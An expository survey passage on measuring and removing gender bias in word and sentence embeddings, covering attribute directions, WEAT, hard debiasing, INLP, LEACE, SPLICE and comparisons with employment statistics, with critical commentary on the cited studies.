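A fixed sentence can also state the attribute, which shows whether context overrides a word's usual association with it. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books and built a gender direction from 60 word pairs. They trained a linear classifier to separate up to 200 occurrences of each word, rather than averaging differences. It classified about 92% of occurrences correctly, including for words not seen in training. The best single dimension reached 77%, but removing it barely changed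 the result, so the model spreads gender over many dimensions.

They then projected professions from 5,148 sentences such as "She is a plumber" onto this direction. The profession's vector should move towards the female side when the subject is a woman, but often it didn't. Projections matched the subject's gender far more often for stereotypical pairings than for unstereotypical ones, and generic job titles tended to fall on the male side even with a female subject.

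Part of the male default may come from leaving out the classifier's constant, *b*. The classifier separates male from female at *w* · *x* + *b* = 0, but Klein and colleagues score professions by the sign of *w* · *x* alone. Unless *b* is close to zero, this shifts every profession towards one gender. This shift would not easily explain the gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical pairings, which is the stronger finding. The model could also store the subject's gender in "she" rather than in "plumber", and this test would miss it. The model was trained on only 26 million words, so larger models may use context better.

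### Nineteen embedding models

Embedding models built for search did respond to context in an earlier and broader comparison. In 2024 Uriot tested 19 models, 13 of which had a place on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public ranking based on 56 datasets. The other six were general language models. He tested three attributes:

- gender, with occupations as the concepts
- age, with character traits such as "stubborn" and "tech-savvy"
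- wealth, with ethnic groups such as "Zulu" and "Scandinavian"

Uriot put each concept into a short text, such as "I want to find information about a person. This person's profession is nurse." After checking with AUC that an attribute direction separated its own terms, he projected the texts' embeddings onto it. He then correlated the projections with stereotype ratings from ten volunteers, who knew how he would use the ratings.

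Models that ranked higher on MTEB tended to have stronger correlations with the ratings, averaged over the three attributes. The correlation between benchmark standing and this measure of bias was 0.79. If that figure covers only the 13 ranked models, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.42 to 0.93, so the trend is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

The trend may arise because bias is easier to measure in better models, rather than because those models are more prejudiced. Higher-ranked models also separated the defining terms better, with a correlation of 0.76 between standing and AUC. A weak model may contain the same associations but give such a poor gender direction that the projections do not detect them. For the same reason, Uriot does not take the low scores of the general language models as evidence that they are unbiased.

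To test whether a correlation could arise by chance, he repeated the calculation with 10,000 random projections and counted how many correlated with the ratings at least as strongly. This is like a permutation test, but it randomises the direction instead of the labels. It suits text embeddings because their vectors often vary mainly along a few directions, so even an arbitrary direction can line up with the ratings. The correlation needed to pass therefore depends on the model. Across the models and texts he tried, a correlation of 0.46 passed at the 5% level in one case, while 0.61 failed in another.

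For gender, 11 of the 19 models passed. The check is somewhat too easy to pass, because Uriot takes the absolute value of the observed correlation but counts only positive random correlations. Counting both signs would roughly double the p-values.

### Adding "This person's gender is unknown"

Uriot also tried to remove the lean by adding a sentence to each text, which for gender was "This person's gender is unknown." If a model added up the vectors of a text's sentences, this would shift every occupation by the same amount and leave the correlation with the ratings unchanged. The correlation can fall only if the new sentence's effect depends on the occupation.

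In two models, the correlation for gender clearly fell, from 0.66 to 0.12 in mxbai-embed-large-v1 and from 0.61 to 0.02 in UAE-Large-V1. In the model with the highest correlation, it fell only from 0.83 to 0.73.

A second test, based on WEAT, compared each occupation's average similarity to female and male terms. Uriot counted how many of 48 occupations were closer to the expected gender and how many were closer to the female terms, then reported the larger share. No model's share was near 0.5, his target for successful debiasing. In seven models the share was 1.0, because every occupation was closer to the female terms when the input stated that the gender was unknown. Uriot calls this "over-compensating".

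His own numbers suggest a simpler explanation for four of the seven models. Without the added sentence, each scored 0.38, or 18 out of 48. Since 18 of the 48 occupations are stereotypically female, this is exactly the score a model would get if all 48 were already closer to the female terms. The occupations also stayed closer to the female terms after "This person is a man." A common offset probably brings the female terms closer to any text, which would have left no occupations for the sentence about unknown gender to move to the female side.

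The shift looks real in other models. The equivalent sentence for wealth, "This person's social status is unknown", gave a share of 1.0 in 12 of the 19 models, including several of the best. But someone of unknown social status sounds unlikely to be rich, so the wording may explain part of the shift. Trying several neutral sentences, including one that names both groups, would help.

Uriot built a small search task to show the consequences. The query was for high-ranking army personnel, and the collection contained 15 relevant passages (five about women, five about men and five with no gender) and five irrelevant ones. Every passage about a man ranked above its otherwise matching passage about a woman. He describes the effect as severe, yet the top ten results contained three passages about men and three about women. His remedy searches once with "This person is a female" and once with the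 male version, and extends the second list until it includes everything in the first. It found all 15 relevant passages, but the original query would also have found them if it had returned 15 results instead of ten.

### A gender axis across 103,000 terms

The largest recent application of an attribute direction covers almost the whole vocabulary instead of a list of occupations. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) tested whether models associate abstract terms more with men than with women. They built a gender axis by averaging the differences between the unit vectors of five word pairs (man–woman, him–her, he–she, male–female and boy–girl). In each of 12 models, ranging from word2vec and BERT to Qwen3 Embedding and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, they computed the cosine similarity between this axis and each of 103,428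 English words and phrases.

People had already rated nearly all the terms from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). In every model, more abstract terms tended to lean further towards the male end. The correlation between male lean and concreteness averaged −0.174 and ranged from −0.233 to −0.066.

| Terms | Average correlation | Average after all controls |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.174 | not reported |
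| Single words | −0.085 | −0.099 |
| Phrases | −0.252 | −0.106 |

For single words, the controls included frequency, length, number of meanings, age of acquisition, emotional tone and part of speech. Frequency matters most because frequent words can show a male association even in shuffled text, but controlling for it made almost no difference. For phrases, the frequency, length and part of speech of their component words explained about half of the association. The pattern remained after nouns for people and explicitly gendered words were removed, and it also appeared in word vectors for Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian.

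The association is robust but small. A correlation of −0.174 means concreteness accounts for about 3% of the variation in gender lean. If we pick two terms at random, the more abstract one will lean further towards male about 56% of the time, or about 53% if we pick only from single words. With this many terms, even a trivial correlation would be statistically significant, so the p-values add little.

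Abstraction does not fully explain the pattern either. Verbs and adverbs leaned male, but adjectives and nouns for events and states, which are also abstract, did not. Guilbeault and Desikan conclude that gender is a core organising principle of concepts, but 3% of the variation is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

They also find that people and chatbots respond to abstract cue words with more male-leaning associations. But they score the responses with the same gender axes, so if abstract cues simply prompt abstract responses, this result follows from the original finding and adds little confirmation. Their analysis of images is more independent. Among search terms that returned any faces, the share of male faces correlated at −0.07 with concreteness, which is in the same direction and even smaller.

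This finding is a reason to match concepts on concreteness as well as frequency when testing occupations. A list of "strategist", "analyst" and "theorist" might lean slightly further towards male than "hairdresser", "florist" and "seamstress" partly because its words are more abstract. But the effect is −0.085 for single words, which is far too small to explain the large leans in standard tests.

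### Job advertisements, stories and biographies

With sentence embeddings, the concept can be an entire document. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to job postings embedded with models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. Postings that stress "agentic" qualities such as assertiveness were closer to male terms than postings that stress "communal" qualities such as cooperation. WEAT compares the two sets of postings with each other, so both could lean male by different amounts. The result therefore does not establish the paper's claim that communal postings must "by construction" be closer to female terms than to male ones.

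In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) scored 23,400 texts written by six language models. They put about 200 stereotypically male words and about 200 stereotypically female words into simple sentences, then averaged each group's vectors to get two centroids. A sentence's score is its cosine with the male centroid minus its cosine with the female centroid. Each text's score is that of its most extreme sentence.

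Cosine similarity to a centroid is divided by the centroid's length, which tends to be shorter when the word list is more varied. A more varied list of male words could therefore make sentences appear to lean male, much as it could with the distances that Garg and colleagues used. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the finding that most stories lean male, because every prompt is measured against the same centroids.

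In the human check, annotators judged the story written with a personality prompt to be the more stereotyped one in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. This supports the finding that personality prompts increase stereotyping, but it doesn't directly validate the score. For that, Kumar and colleagues would need to report how often the story that annotators chose was also the more stereotyped one according to the score.

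Yadav's recruitment audit measures bias differently. She tested LaBSE and five E5 models on 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. Within each profession, she calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies, and treated lower similarity as more bias. She also used StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions, and scored how much more similar the stereotypical completions were to their context than the anti-stereotypical ones. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

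| Model | Similarity of men's and women's biographies | StereoSet, profession | StereoSet, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.383 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 |
| E5-Base | 0.776 | 0.0018 | −0.0017 |
| E5-Base, binary | 0.764 | −0.0002 | 0.0142 |
| E5-Large, binary | 0.719 | −0.0015 | 0.0064 |
| E5-Base, distilled | 0.599 | 0.0129* | 0.0132* |
| E5-Large, distilled | 0.585 | 0.0066* | 0.0025 |

The "binary" models were trained to tell relevant pairs of texts from irrelevant ones, and the "distilled" models were trained to imitate another model's output. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias, based mainly on a drop in similarity from 0.776 to 0.599.

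The statistics are better than in many such audits. An earlier version of the analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although each biography appears in thousands of pairs, and gave a p-value near zero for a difference of 0.0046. Yadav replaced it with a paired test across the 28 professions. Distillation still lowered similarity in all 28.

The trouble is what the similarity measures. Let *m̄* and *f̄* be the average vectors of the men's and women's biographies in a profession. For unit vectors, Yadav's score is *m̄* · *f̄*, whereas the squared distance between the groups is:

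$$\|\bar m - \bar f\|^2 = \|\bar m\|^2 + \|\bar f\|^2 - 2\,\bar m \cdot \bar f$$

The first two terms on the right are the average similarities within each gender, which the audit's score doesn't include. Suppose that in one model the average cosine between biographies is 0.60, whatever their genders. The groups coincide, yet the model scores 0.60. In another model, the average is 0.85 within each gender and 0.78 between them. The groups are apart, but the score of 0.78 makes this model look less biased than the first.

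Distillation may simply have spread all the biographies out. When Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the main components, the effect became unstable and sometimes reversed. She accepts that the similarity scores are not conclusive alone and relies on their agreement with StereoSet, but that agreement is mostly limited to professions. For race, the distilled base model scored lower than the original (−0.0004 against 0.0094). For gender, the binary version scored slightly but not significantly higher than the distilled one.

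A lean requires a third text, such as a job advertisement, that can be closer to one group than to the other, so even a proper gap between men's and women's biographies would not be a lean. If one man's biography is at (0.6, 0.8) and one woman's is at (0.6, −0.8), their cosine is −0.28, so they are very different, but an advertisement at (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with each and leans neither way. If the biographies are instead at (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), their cosine is 0.84, which would be much less biased by Yadav's measure. Yet an advertisement at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.936 with the man's biography and 0.600 with the woman's, a lean of 0.336 towards the man. For recruitment, the advertisement's lean is more relevant because it affects who ranks first.

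### Projections and interventions

A projection shows that a vector contains a difference, but the model may not use that difference. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) combines projections with interventions that change the vectors while the model is running. The usual test projects occupations onto a gender direction. This paper builds a direction for expertise and tests whether a user's demographic group moves the model's vector along it.

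The expertise direction is the average vector of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" minus the average for sentences from beginners. The researchers then asked work-related questions, adding "For reference, I'm a woman" or another description, and projected the final token's vector onto this direction. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3-8B, using a middle layer in each.

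College graduates generally scored higher than people who had never attended college, and adults scored higher than children, which suggests that the direction reflects something like expertise. Attributes that should not matter also affected scores, but not always in line with familiar stereotypes. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to users who described themselves as low-income, Hispanic or Black. The evidence for race and gender is inconsistent, however, because the caption to the main results reports no significant differences between these groups.

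To intervene, Fuentes and Mueller added a multiple of the expertise vector *e* to the model's hidden vector *h*:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha e$$

A positive α pushes the model towards "expert" and a negative one towards "novice". Pushing towards "expert" made answers harder to read, as measured by sentence length and vocabulary. The researchers also had the models judge 111 CVs for an IT job, with these results:

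| Model | Hired, pushed towards expert | Hired, no push | Hired, pushed towards novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The direction can therefore affect decisions, which projections alone could not show. Without any push, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. The projections alone would suggest that expertise counts against a candidate, but the intervention suggests that it counts in the candidate's favor.

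Although a large push changes decisions, a small demographic difference may not. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, even where the expertise scores did. A closer test would be to push each CV by exactly the gap between two groups and count how many decisions change.

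## Removing an attribute direction and what remains afterwards

An obvious way to try to remove gender information from an embedding is to subtract each word's component along the gender direction. This makes each treated word's projection on that direction exactly zero, but a good part of the word's association with gender usually remains.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues call their repair hard debiasing. It starts with the gender direction *g*, the first principal component of ten word pairs. The next step, neutralising, subtracts a word's component along *g* and scales the result back to length 1:

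$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

The toy vector for "nurse" is (0.96, −0.28), and the unit direction from "man" to "woman" is (0, −1). Subtracting the component of "nurse" along this direction, which is 0.28, leaves (0.96, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after rescaling to unit length. The cosine between "nurse" and "man" changes from 0.600 to 0.800, and the cosine between "nurse" and "woman" changes from 0.936 to 0.800.

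Neutralising "queen" or "father" would destroy their meaning, so someone has to decide which words to treat. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions, used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449, and treated the rest of the 3 million words and phrases as neutral. The longer list was poor, and Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that it contains "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". Debiasing was meant to keep appropriate analogies and remove stereotyped ones, but with this list it did roughly the opposite, keeping only 16.5% of the strongly gendered appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones.

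Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same subtraction but changed which words it applied to. They neutralised a word only if it projected further onto a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife, than onto one built from pairs such as man–woman. The survival rates became 94.9% and 36.7%.

The last step, equalising, deals with the gendered pairs themselves. A neutralised word has no component along *g*, but the two words of a pair can also differ in other ways. "Babysit", for instance, is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Equalising gives both words the same vector outside *g*, namely the pair's average there, *ν*, and places them at equal distances on either side of zero:

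$$\nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; g$$

Suppose "female" is at (0.6, −0.8) and "male" is at (1, 0). Their average is (0.8, −0.4), so *ν* is (0.8, 0), and the pair moves to (0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6). The neutralised "nurse" has a cosine of 0.6 with "female" and 1.0 with "male" before this step, and 0.8 with both afterwards. The step also removes legitimate differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb.

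Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 highest-scoring she–he analogies in the Google News embedding to be stereotyped before hard debiasing, and 6% afterwards. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points. There was less evidence on associations between neutral words. "Receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations nearest to "softball", but "bookkeeper" stayed.

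### The debiasing theorem

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that subtraction can fully remove bias, under conditions that hard debiasing does not meet. Let *M* be the table of co-occurrence statistics that word2vec or GloVe compresses, so that *M*<sub>w,x</sub> measures how strongly *w* goes with *x* in the text. They call a word *w* unbiased with respect to a set *S* of word pairs if *M*<sub>w,x</sub> = *M*<sub>w,y</sub> for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *S*. The differences between the paired words' vectors have a span, which is the set of all directions that combinations of them can produce. Subtracting a word's whole component in that span makes the word unbiased with respect to *S* in the table rebuilt from the new vectors.

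The proof takes one line. If the embedding reproduces *M* exactly and, as in the derivation of RIPA, each context vector is the word's usual vector multiplied by λ, then:

$$M_{w,x} - M_{w,y} = \lambda\, w \cdot (x - y)$$

The repaired *w* is at right angles to every difference *x* − *y*, so the right-hand side is zero.

The argument fails if the vectors are rescaled to length 1, as does RIPA's link with the text. It also fails if only the first principal component is removed. For example, suppose two pairs have differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). The first component is horizontal, and removing it from the word (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). The inner products of (0, 1) with the differences are 1 and −1, so the two pairs give the word opposite leanings. The theorem also describes an ideal case, because no real embedding reproduces *M* without error.

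Even in that case, the guarantee covers only the pairs in *S*. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of a repair based on man–woman, which is guaranteed to work for policeman–policewoman only if the two difference vectors are parallel. Such vectors seldom are. Those of the ten standard gender pairs have an average cosine of about 0.5 with one another, and removing one of two directions with a cosine of 0.5 leaves 87% of the other's length.

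The definition of "unbiased" also doesn't restrict how two neutral words relate to each other. A corpus could mention nurses equally often with "he" and "she" and still frequently mention them alongside receptionists.

### Words that still keep the same company

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested these similarities between supposedly neutral words. They examined the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe whose training pushes gender into the last number of each vector so that users can drop it. They removed words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest by their projection onto the he–she direction before debiasing.

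One test used an algorithm to sort the repaired vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without gender labels. Another trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and used it to predict the former gender of 4,000 others. A third counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had leaned male and correlated that count with the word's own former lean.

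| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, ordinary | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers former lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg also found that WEAT associations remained when they used first names as the gendered words. For maths and arts, the p-value in the hard-debiased embedding was 0.00016.

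These results are consistent with the theorem. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, correctly, that a handful of pairs cannot capture all of gender, but there is a simpler reason. For two unit vectors, removing *g* changes their inner product by (*w* · *g*)(*v* · *g*). The occupations in the Google News embedding had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with *g*, so the change for two typical occupations is about 0.006. "Nurse" moves slightly away from "woman" but stays about as close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" as before.

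An invented example shows how a classifier can then recover the lean. Let the first number be the gender direction and the second be anything that goes with it in the text, such as care work:

| Word | Before | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| engineer | (0.6, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| pilot | (0.5, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

All four words score zero on gender, and the second number still separates them perfectly.

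However, the 92.5% does not measure how much bias remains. In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell (2023) rightly object that nobody knows how dispersed such words ought to be, because their meanings partly predict their stereotypes. The most female words in Gonen and Goldberg's list include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male include "rookie" and "training camp". Words about clothing and babies would cluster apart from words about sport even in a society without gender stereotypes.

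Gonen and Goldberg's main conclusion still holds, because it requires only that a word's former gender lean be recoverable after the direction is removed. They write that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it". Subtracting an embedding's component along any direction, even a random one, leaves a value of zero on that direction, so the zero is not evidence that the association is gone.

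### Removing directions until a classifier fails

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data choose the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors. With two groups, its weights form a direction.
2. Subtract every vector's component along that direction. The classifier now has nothing to work with.
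3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the larger group.

The goal of removal is linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection on GloVe embeddings, using 7,500 words that leaned male on the he–she direction, 7,500 that leaned female and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

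They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing the differences of the ten hand-picked standard pairs. A linear classifier got 54.4% of words right after INLP but 80.7% after removing the differences, even though the debiasing theorem prescribes removing all ten.

INLP did less well on other tests. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Words no longer clustered by their former gender lean, but the correlation between a profession's former lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this correlation can overstate the problem, because "chemist" will count as male-leaning as long as it is near other science words that used to lean male.

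Thirty-five rounds of INLP may also be more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed a single direction, the difference between the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning vector. This prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words, but INLP had better WEAT scores.

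### LEACE: equal averages with the smallest change

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that an attribute is linearly guarded, meaning that the vectors don't help a linear classifier predict it, if and only if every group has the same average vector. One subtraction can be enough because it can make those averages equal. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on that group's average vector. Under any convex measure of error, which includes the usual ones, the classifier does no better than if each vector were replaced by its group's average. If the averages are equal, it can do no better than give everyone the same answer.

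Many subtractions make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the vectors least. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that correlates with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. Write Δ for the difference between the two groups' averages, μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. If Σ is invertible, the three steps reduce for two groups to:

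$$r(x) = x - \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}\, \Delta$$

Each vector moves along Δ, as in ordinary projection, but by a different distance. Take two invented groups with averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that Δ is horizontal:

| Group | Vector | After ordinary projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
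| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Ordinary projection and LEACE both make the groups identical in this example, but the average squared change is 2 for projection and 1 for LEACE. LEACE also preserves the tendency of the two numbers to rise and fall together. It can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

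For measuring leans, LEACE offers a much stronger guarantee than hard debiasing. After LEACE, the words labeled male and the words labeled female that were used to fit it have the same average projection on *every* direction. Their distributions can still differ. If group A's vectors lie at −1 and 1 on a line and group B's all lie at 0, the averages match, but a rule based on distance from zero separates the groups perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The guarantee also depends on the labels. If they come from the he–she direction, LEACE erases whatever that direction happened to measure.

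### Gender within a profession

An attribute may also remain predictable within parts of a set of vectors after it can no longer be predicted from the set as a whole. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158.

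*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that may explain the rebound. Suppose a collection contains only nurses and engineers, 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are engineers. Let *n* and *e* be the average vectors for the two jobs, and suppose men and women in the same job have the same average. The average woman is then 0.8*n* + 0.2*e* and the average man 0.2*n* + 0.8*e*, a difference of 0.6(*n* − *e*). LEACE makes this difference zero, so the two job averages become equal and a linear classifier can no longer tell nurses from engineers. The vectors can keep linear information about the job only if the averages for men and women differ within at least one job.

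He and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces instead of text. In all four vision models they tried, LEACE left the sensitive attribute detectable among photographs with the same task label. The algebra applies equally to CVs, and it matters a lot there because a search for a nurse mostly ranks nurses against one another.

Their paper also warns against the common practice of testing LEACE on the data used to fit it. The best linear classifier must score an AUC of exactly 0.5 on that data, regardless of how it would score on new data, so the test is as uninformative as reporting a zero projection after subtracting the projection.

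### SPLICE: keeping the information a task needs

Erasing gender can damage what a vector says about a profession, since the two go together in the text. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to LEACE to prevent this. Let Σ<sub>xz</sub> be the covariance of the vectors with the unwanted attribute and Σ<sub>xy</sub> their covariance with the label worth keeping. Their method, SPLICE, finds the matrix *P* that changes the vectors least while satisfying:

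$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

The first condition gives the same guarantee against linear classifiers as LEACE, and the second preserves the relationship with the useful label. If both covariances point along the same line, no matrix can satisfy both conditions.

Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if someone retrains a linear classifier on the repaired vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), which is a common situation. The choice between them matters when the training includes such a penalty, or when the rest of the model stays fixed.

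They tested the fixed case on the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score, because "waitress" is female by definition and "nurse" only by stereotype. The table shows how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. A value of 1 means no influence.

| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
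|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the influence of the stereotype and reversed it slightly. SPLICE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE did, but in the Llama 2 models it increased that influence, raising the multiplier by more than half. Evidently, a model's behaviour can change even when a covariance is held constant. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

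### Effects on other attributes

Subtraction can also increase leans that nobody was trying to change. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, study this in the vision-language model CLIP. Let *Pv* be the part of a vector *v* that the repair removes. For any attribute at right angles to the removed part, the lean afterwards is:

$$\text{lean after} = \frac{\|v\|}{\|v - Pv\|} \times \text{lean before}$$

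Removing an attribute direction from an embedding *v* shortens the vector. Cosine similarity divides by the vector's length, so any nonzero similarity to an attribute direction at right angles to the removed one grows in magnitude. For example, if *v* has length 1 and the removed part has length 0.6, the remainder has length 0.8 and these similarities grow by 25%. If the two directions are not at right angles, the removal also changes the dot product, which can raise or lower the result.

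How much this matters depends on what the repair removes. Hard debiasing removes only the difference between "man" and "woman", which lengthens the toy "nurse" by a factor of 1/0.96 and so raises its other leans by 4%. The increase would be about 0.3% for a typical occupation in the Google News embedding. The projection that Gerych and colleagues analyse removes the group vectors themselves, including everything they share. In the toy example, "man" and "woman" span the whole plane, so this projection would leave nothing of "nurse".

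The growth factor is the same for all of a query's similarities, so it cannot reorder the search results by itself. The order changes because the removed part no longer counts toward the score and the remaining attributes make up a larger share of it.

WRING, an alternative to projection, rotates the vector instead of shortening it. It replaces the removed part with one of equal length that is equally similar to every group. Across three CLIP models and datasets of faces and dogs, projection changed bias on the untreated attribute much more, and less predictably, than WRING did. Projection did not always increase that bias.

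The results of an accuracy test were less clear. Gerych and colleagues removed gender and then measured how unevenly the model recognised hair colour across groups defined by other attributes. The gap by age rose from 1.57 points to 5.05 after projection and 4.07 after WRING. The gap by skin tone rose from 5.30 points to 6.36 after projection and 8.88 after WRING, so WRING did worse than projection on skin tone. It is safer to measure race and age bias before and after any repair aimed at gender, whichever method is used.

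### Testing a repair with something it has not seen

George and colleagues warn that using the same words to repair an embedding and to measure it makes the repair look more effective than it is. They instead run WEAT between two sets of stereotyped words, such as professions and adjectives, with no explicitly gendered words in the test. In ordinary text, "handsome" and "engineer" are both associated with men, so they occur together more often than "sentimental" and "engineer" do, even in sentences with no mention of gender. Balancing "engineer" between "he" and "she" does not remove this link.

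Tests designed to catch this problem can also have it. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *Debiasing with Sufficient Projection* that their method roughly halved accuracy on Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test in GloVe, which would be close to chance. But they built the method from the 9,000 most male and 9,000 most female words on the he–she direction, and the test uses the 500 most extreme words of each gender. If both sets come from the same ranking, every test word was also used to build the method. The result would then show that the method works on those words, but not whether it works on others.

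A fair test measures the remaining bias with words that were not used to estimate the direction. With ten gender pairs, a researcher can estimate the direction from five, remove it, and then measure leans with the other five and with first names. Similarly, a researcher using classifiers should estimate the direction and train the classifier on one set of words, then score it on another. The test should include both linear and nonlinear classifiers, with a separate score within each profession. Removing an equal number of random directions gives a baseline, as Belrose and colleagues did when they erased parts of speech from language models. If "nurse" scores zero with she–he after the removal but still leans 0.05 towards women's names that were not used to estimate the direction, the researcher should report the 0.05.

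## Whether the score predicts social facts or model behaviour

A bias score may reflect the society that produced the text, match the stereotypes people hold, or predict what a system built on the embedding will do. Researchers sometimes treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, but a score could closely match employment figures and still fail to predict whether a hiring tool ranks women lower.

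### Leans and employment figures

The best-known evidence that leans reflect society comes from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. They scored 50 occupations with WEFAT, which divides a word's lean by the spread of its cosines. In a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, taken from 2015 US labour statistics. For 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84.

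Other comparisons gave lower figures. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) found a correlation of 0.57 between the leans of 62 occupations and UK employment statistics. Garg and colleagues expressed women's share of the workforce, *p*, as log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when half the workers are women. Across 66 occupations in the Google News embedding, leans explained 46% of the variation in these log-odds. The results for two GloVe embeddings were much weaker.

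| Embedding | Study | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web pages | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 0.90 | 81% |
| GloVe, web pages | Garg and colleagues | 0.36 | 13% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | Sutton and colleagues | 0.57 | 32% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | Garg and colleagues | 0.29 | 9% |
| word2vec, Google News | Garg and colleagues | 0.68 | 46% |

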